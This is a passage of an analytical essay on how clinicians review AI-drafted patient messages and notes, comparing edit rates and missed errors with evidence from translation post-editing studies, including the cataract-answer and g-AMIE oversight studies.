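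Low use complicates comparisons between clinicians' edit rates and those of translators. If clinicians discard the drafts they dislike and edit the rest, the edit rate covers only drafts that were already close to what they wanted. Suppose one hospital's clinicians use every draft and change 40% of the text on average, while another's use only the best fifth and change 10%. The second hospital's software could still be as bad as the first's, or worse.

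The evidence on time is also weaker than for translation. In a trial by Tai-Seale and colleagues (2024), which Hu and colleagues summarise, primary care physicians with access to drafts spent more time reading, spent no less time replying, and sent longer messages. Garcia and colleagues (2024) found no change in reading or writing time, but clinicians reported a lower workload and less exhaustion. The most favourable result is from researchers at New York University, who found that drafts reduced response times by about 7%, or 20 seconds, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. The researchers also warned that reviewing and editing drafts might offset the gain.

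### Errors that doctors sent

An open-ended task still has wrong answers. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI drafts in a simulation. Four of the drafts contained a serious error:

- a misspelled drug name;
- out-of-date advice about COVID-19 vaccination;
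- no recognition that the patient's symptoms could mean a blood clot;
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that at least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and 35% to 45% sent the faulty drafts unchanged. Only one doctor corrected all four faulty drafts. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

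These figures also show that an edit is weak evidence of careful review. For each of the four drafts, at least 13 of the 20 doctors missed the error, but at most nine sent the draft unedited. So at least four doctors per draft changed something and still left the error in. A hospital that used edits to identify careful reviewers would have counted these doctors among them.

The doctors missed these errors even though they could have found at least two of them without looking anything up. The patients' messages contained the warning signs of the clot and the ketoacidosis. The correct response was not a matter of taste, since no competent doctor would choose to treat ketoacidosis as a stomach bug. Like the unaided translators in *QE4PE*, the doctors missed more than half of the planted errors. That supports the view that translation findings carry over, at least for critical errors in otherwise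 good drafts.

The comparison is limited because a doctor has to make a diagnosis to recognise ketoacidosis, whereas a post-editor can spot a swapped number by glancing at the source. All the doctors received drafts, so the experiment can't show how many would have missed the ketoacidosis if they had answered the child's parent from scratch. It was also a simulation with 20 people, so no patient depended on the replies.

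The doctors' opinions did not reflect their performance. Medical Economics reports that 90% said they trusted the AI and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

### Which drafts clinicians choose

Live systems offer larger samples, but it is harder to know which drafts are wrong. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) used messages from Stanford Health Care to develop a list of 59 types of error. These include using another patient's data, answering only part of the question, lacking empathy, and failing to tell a patient to seek urgent care. They consider edit distance too superficial because it doesn't separate faults of style from clinical ones.

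They then had a language model apply the list to 1,570 drafts. They gave it up to five similar messages, with the replies clinicians had sent, as a guide to what was normal at Stanford.

| | Drafts | Errors found | Errors per draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician used the draft | 132 | 36 | 0.27 |
| Clinician discarded the draft | 1,438 | 989 | 0.69 |

Clinicians therefore seem to choose better drafts. The errors that made up a smaller share in used drafts than in discarded ones were mostly obvious, such as incomplete answers, the wrong patient's name in the greeting, and a lack of empathy. Missed escalations of care, where the draft should have sent the patient to more urgent help, made up a larger share. Chen and colleagues expected this, because a clinician can see a wrong name at once but has to think beyond the draft to notice a missing warning.

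The evidence for their explanation is very thin, though it is plausible and matches the translation studies in which editors left in errors that read well. The share of missed escalations rose by 1.1 percentage points, and there were only 36 errors in 132 used drafts. The rise therefore amounts to one or two cases at most, whether the percentages refer to errors or to drafts. Used drafts also contained far fewer errors overall, so a given used draft may even have been less likely to miss an escalation than a discarded one.

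The automatic checker also made many mistakes. On 100 messages that a physician reviewed, it assigned exactly the same error types as the physician in only half. It found errors in 36 messages, while the physician found errors in 57. The researchers deliberately included many drafts that software had flagged, so these aren't typical error rates. The checker was particularly poor at detecting when a draft broke the clinic's own procedures, which staff often know but nobody has written down.

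Most importantly for the comparison with post-editing, the checker examined the drafts, not the messages clinicians sent, so some of the 36 errors may never have reached a patient. The study shows which drafts clinicians selected, but not how well they corrected them.

### What an edit rate can mean

Suppose the first clinician's short allergy reply is an AI draft, and three doctors send it unchanged. All three have an edit rate of 0%, although one would have written much the same thing, another would have asked about shortness of breath but thinks the short reply is good enough, and the third hasn't read it.

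Accepting a draft that differs from what one would have written is a smaller problem in translation. The translator may not have chosen the same wording, but the meaning should be the same, so a low edit rate usually shows either that the draft was accurate or that she missed something. For a reply to a patient, a low rate can also mean that the doctor adopted somebody else's clinical approach. That may be harmless, or it may gradually change how a clinic treats its patients without anyone deciding to change it.

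A high edit rate is also hard to interpret, because a doctor who insisted on her own content would have to replace about three-quarters of even a colleague's acceptable reply. If a draft has long pleasantries, a doctor can reverse its advice and still have a low edit rate. In examples from the trial by Tai-Seale and colleagues, physicians kept the pleasantries and made substantive changes to the rest.

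Edit rates may still be useful for comparing two drafting systems if the same clinicians receive drafts from both at random and can't discard the ones they dislike, because personal preferences would then affect both systems equally. Even so, the system with the better score might not write medically better replies. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) compared Epic's drafts for 51 messages with drafts from two models that a hospital ran itself. Clinicians thought the hospital's drafts would need less editing, but those drafts were better mainly in completeness and empathy, and less so in correctness.

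A hospital would need other information to interpret a low edit rate. Its software already records how long a message stays open, so the hospital could identify a doctor who sends a 50-word draft after two seconds, but not one who looks at it for a minute and misses the point. Planting errors in drafts, as Biro and colleagues did in their experiment, would show how many serious mistakes get through.

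To detect priming, the hospital could prepare two acceptable drafts for the same message, one that only asks questions and one that also recommends an appointment. Half of its doctors would get each draft. If they mostly sent whichever version they received, the low edit rate would show that they were willing to accept the draft, since the two versions couldn't both be what they would have written. Second readers would then need to judge whether each reply was safe and answered the patient's question. If they judged it by how closely it resembled the reply they would have written, they would mark a good reply as bad about as often as they would a good reply written by a colleague.

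## Longer drafts and missing content

Guo and colleagues reviewed 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients and report that drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own messages and that measured time savings were inconsistent. Longer drafts take more time to read, but the safety concern is that more errors will remain after review, either because length itself makes people less careful or because there is more to check.

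A longer draft contains more claims and is more likely to state the same fact in several places, and those statements must be consistent. It may also look so thorough that nobody checks whether anything is missing.

### More claims in the same time

The invented doctor from the earlier example has 15 minutes for a draft with 12 claims, two of them wrong. Reading it takes 1.5 minutes, each check takes 2, and each error takes 1 to fix. She has time for six checks, which on average catch one error and leave one. If the draft doubles to 24 claims and four errors, reading takes 3 minutes. Six checks would take up the other 12 and leave no time to fix anything, so she can make only five. On average, she then catches fewer than one error and leaves about 3.2, roughly three times as many as in the shorter draft.

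If she had 30 minutes for the longer draft, she could check 12 claims and catch half the errors, the same share as before. So in this example, the share of errors she misses rises only because her time doesn't grow with the draft. Length itself would matter if she checked the twentieth claim less carefully than the second, even with plenty of time.

No published experiment appears to have varied the length of a draft and counted the errors that reviewers left in. The claim that longer drafts lead to more retained errors is therefore an inference. A direct test would plant the same two errors in a short draft and in a version padded with correct statements, and give only some reviewers a time limit. If reviewers without a limit still missed more errors in the padded version, length would have an effect apart from time pressure.

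The closest translation evidence concerns long sentences. *Comparing human perceptions of post-editing effort with post-editing operations* (Koponen, 2012) compared how much editing sentences seemed to need with how much they got. Three professional translators had scored Spanish machine translations of English news sentences. Koponen picked 37 sentences that had seemed to need changes to at least half the text but received few, and 37 with similar edit rates that had looked easy to edit.

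The sentences that looked laborious averaged 40 words and punctuation marks, compared with 19 for the others. Yet editors had changed about the same share of words in each group (23% and 21%). Koponen suggests that length may make it harder to see what needs changing and to plan the edits. But the longer sentences also needed more reordering, and moving words over a distance was linked to low scores about as strongly as length was. The scores also reflect how hard the work looked, which may be only weakly related to how many errors the editors missed.

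### Statements that have to agree

Some errors are inconsistencies between sentences. If a discharge summary gives a dose of 5 mg on the first page and 2.5 mg on the third, each sentence is plausible by itself. If the dose appears ten times, there are 45 pairs of mentions that could conflict. A reviewer who knows the right dose only has to check the ten mentions, but one who doesn't has to notice that two of them conflict.

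People do notice more when they see the whole text. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) asked professional translators whether a human or a machine translation of Chinese news better conveyed the meaning. Leaving out ties, the translators chose the human version in 86 of 189 comparisons of single sentences, which shows no clear preference, and in 104 of 178 comparisons of whole articles, a significant majority.

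In one six-sentence article, the machine called the same app "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move". Someone who sees only one of those sentences can't tell that the names conflict.

The translators were choosing between finished texts, not editing, and they often disagreed with one another. The system also translated each sentence separately, so a language model that drafts a whole document may be more consistent. Still, people judged better when they saw more text, which is a reason not to blame length alone.

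In 2020 experiments on text layout, Läubli and colleagues found that translators identified errors within a sentence faster when the software showed the text sentence by sentence, but revised most accurately and efficiently when the text was continuous. Doctors and lawyers usually see an AI draft as continuous text, so they may find it easier than translators do to notice that two pages disagree.

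A single problem also takes more work to fix in a long document. The *APEX-VW* collection of healthcare translations includes a document of about 16,000 words in which "virtual ward" occurs 254 times. The machine translated it as *sala virtual* 219 times, *unidad virtual* 15 times and in several other ways the rest of the time, so the post-editor had to choose one term to use throughout. In a shorter document the machine used *sala virtual* consistently, but the linguists preferred *unidad de hospitalización virtual*.

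That change replaces one word and adds two. If the linguist made it in all 35 places where the term occurs, this one decision produced over 100 edits, roughly a quarter to a third of the document's total. So a high edit rate in a long document can come from very few decisions. The paper doesn't count the inconsistencies that remained after proofreading.

Some software also checks consistency separately. The system in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) reassembles the full document for this check. For its other checks, it splits the text into individual sentences, partly because language models tend to skip material in long inputs. This design is for software, but a human reviewer could also check facts sentence by sentence and then read the whole draft for contradictions.

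### How omissions escape review

Translation software makes a missing sentence easy to see. Here is an invented leaflet for a patient on a blood thinner:

| English source | Italian draft |
|---|---|
| Take one tablet each morning. | Prenda una compressa ogni mattina. |
| Do not take ibuprofen with this medicine. | |
| Call your doctor if you notice unusual bruising. | Chiami il medico se nota lividi insoliti. |

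Even someone who knows no Italian can see the empty cell. A language model might draft this message to the same patient: "Take one tablet each morning. Call your doctor if you notice unusual bruising." This draft also omits the ibuprofen warning, but it has no gap where the warning should be. The doctor could check both sentences, find them correct and send an incomplete message.

A reviewer can find an omission only by comparing the draft with something else, such as the chart or her own idea of what the patient needs to know. The emergency doctors in Melbourne who restored so much missing content had just seen the patient. A lawyer whose draft omits a contrary decision may have nothing comparable to check it against.

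Side-by-side segments don't expose every omission either. If the machine drops a clause from a long sentence, the translation's cell is shorter but not empty. Koponen noticed that some post-edited sentences were missing parts of the source, sometimes entire clauses. These were isolated cases that Koponen didn't examine in detail, so it isn't clear whether the machine or the editor dropped the words.

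A longer draft could omit less, but the extra text may not be what the reviewer would have added. Seegmiller and colleagues used a trained classifier to estimate how often replies to patients contained different kinds of content. The drafts came from three small language models given only basic instructions.

| Content | Clinicians' replies | AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
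| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
| Treatment plan | 19% | 82% |

The models mostly offered explanations and plans, while clinicians often asked for more information first. When the researchers described the expected themes in the instructions, the share of drafts that included questions about symptoms rose to 26%, so changing the instructions can partly fix this omission.

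Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives an example from the same research. A 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux was worried about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medication might require some change in diet. A physician replaced that with a question about whether she could be pregnant. Checking the diet advice would not have led anyone to that question.

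### When a long reply is the better one

The best evidence in favour of long drafts is *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025). Nine eye doctors in India answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft by GPT-4o, and a third told the model what to change. Other doctors rated the answers without knowing how their colleagues had produced them.

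| | Written from scratch | Edited draft |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 90 characters | 335 characters |
| Average time | 52 seconds | 28 seconds |
| Answers rated harmful | 14 | 7 |

The edited answers scored significantly higher for accuracy, completeness and safety. Some of the answers written from scratch were so short that they left out important advice. The researchers give an example of a harmful answer, in which a doctor was asked whether a patient should rest completely after surgery and replied that the patient could resume daily activities.

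But doctors edited only 34 of the 144 drafts. Deletions were the most common edit, with 39, compared with 27 substitutions and 14 additions. The edited answers still averaged 264 characters, nearly three times the length of answers that doctors wrote themselves. One doctor left in advice to wait a week before washing one's hair, though he would have said two weeks, because the draft was "not completely wrong".

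The doctors' descriptions of their work fit the explanation of why editors miss omissions. They worried about forgetting something when they wrote from scratch, but concentrated on finding problems in the existing text when they edited. For general questions about a common operation, the model's long answer may cover most of what a doctor would forget. The study gives less reason for confidence when the missing point depends on one patient's history.

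Sharma and colleagues also provide a way to examine an opinion from Tim Burdick, a family doctor who worked on the Dartmouth study. He told Dartmouth that editing 75% of a message may take a physician more time and energy than writing it from scratch. He guessed that physicians would need to edit less than 30% for drafts to have a substantial benefit. The team has yet to measure how long doctors spend editing.

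The guess is reasonable as a warning about poor drafts, but a percentage can't be the whole answer. It ignores how quick deletions are and how long checks can take, and what it means depends on the length of the draft. In the cataract study, 30% of a typical draft was about 105 characters, more than the average answer a doctor wrote from scratch. The drafts that doctors did edit ended up about a quarter shorter, and they took 50 seconds on average, almost as long as the 52 seconds for writing an answer. Nearly all the time saved came from drafts that doctors accepted unchanged. (The drafts they edited may have answered harder questions, so the two times aren't a perfect comparison.)

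### The long notes of g-AMIE

A simulated study of medical oversight comes closer to testing what happens when doctors edit long notes. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested g-AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text and drafts a note and a message to the patient. Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. For comparison, a group of early-career doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same job. More experienced doctors then edited and approved the drafts. They could see the interview transcript on the same screen but did not know who had written each draft.

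g-AMIE's notes were considerably longer than the human ones, took slightly longer to review and drew more edits. Many of those edits were cuts, such as deleting the reasons for preferring one diagnosis to another. The extra edits don't mean that the content was worse. The reviewing doctors saw a clinically significant reason to change the plan in 50% of g-AMIE's notes, compared with 60% and 58% in the two human groups.

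Independent doctors rated the notes before and after editing and found no statistically significant improvement in quality of care, including in how appropriate the diagnoses and treatment plans were. Editing did not improve the diagnoses in 93.3% of the g-AMIE scenarios, and made them worse in 21.7%.

Vedadi and colleagues suspect that the length of g-AMIE's notes added to the reviewers' mental workload, but they found no significant correlation between length and the ratings. The reviewers also had less to improve in g-AMIE's notes, since its first-choice diagnosis was right in 81.7% of scenarios, against 53.3% and 63.3% for the human groups. The researchers suggest that editors and raters may have had different ideas of what a good note is, since an editor might cut text for a busy colleague while a rater looks for completeness. Nobody gave the reviewers a short version of the same note,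 so the study can't separate the effect of length from the other differences between g-AMIE and the human authors.

One of g-AMIE's errors shows why cutting a long note can be risky. The system missed a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, then gave a justification for ranking gallbladder inflammation as less likely. A doctor who reads that justification might remember the pain from the transcript and correct the diagnosis. If she deletes it to shorten the note, the wrong ranking remains without an explanation the next reader could question.
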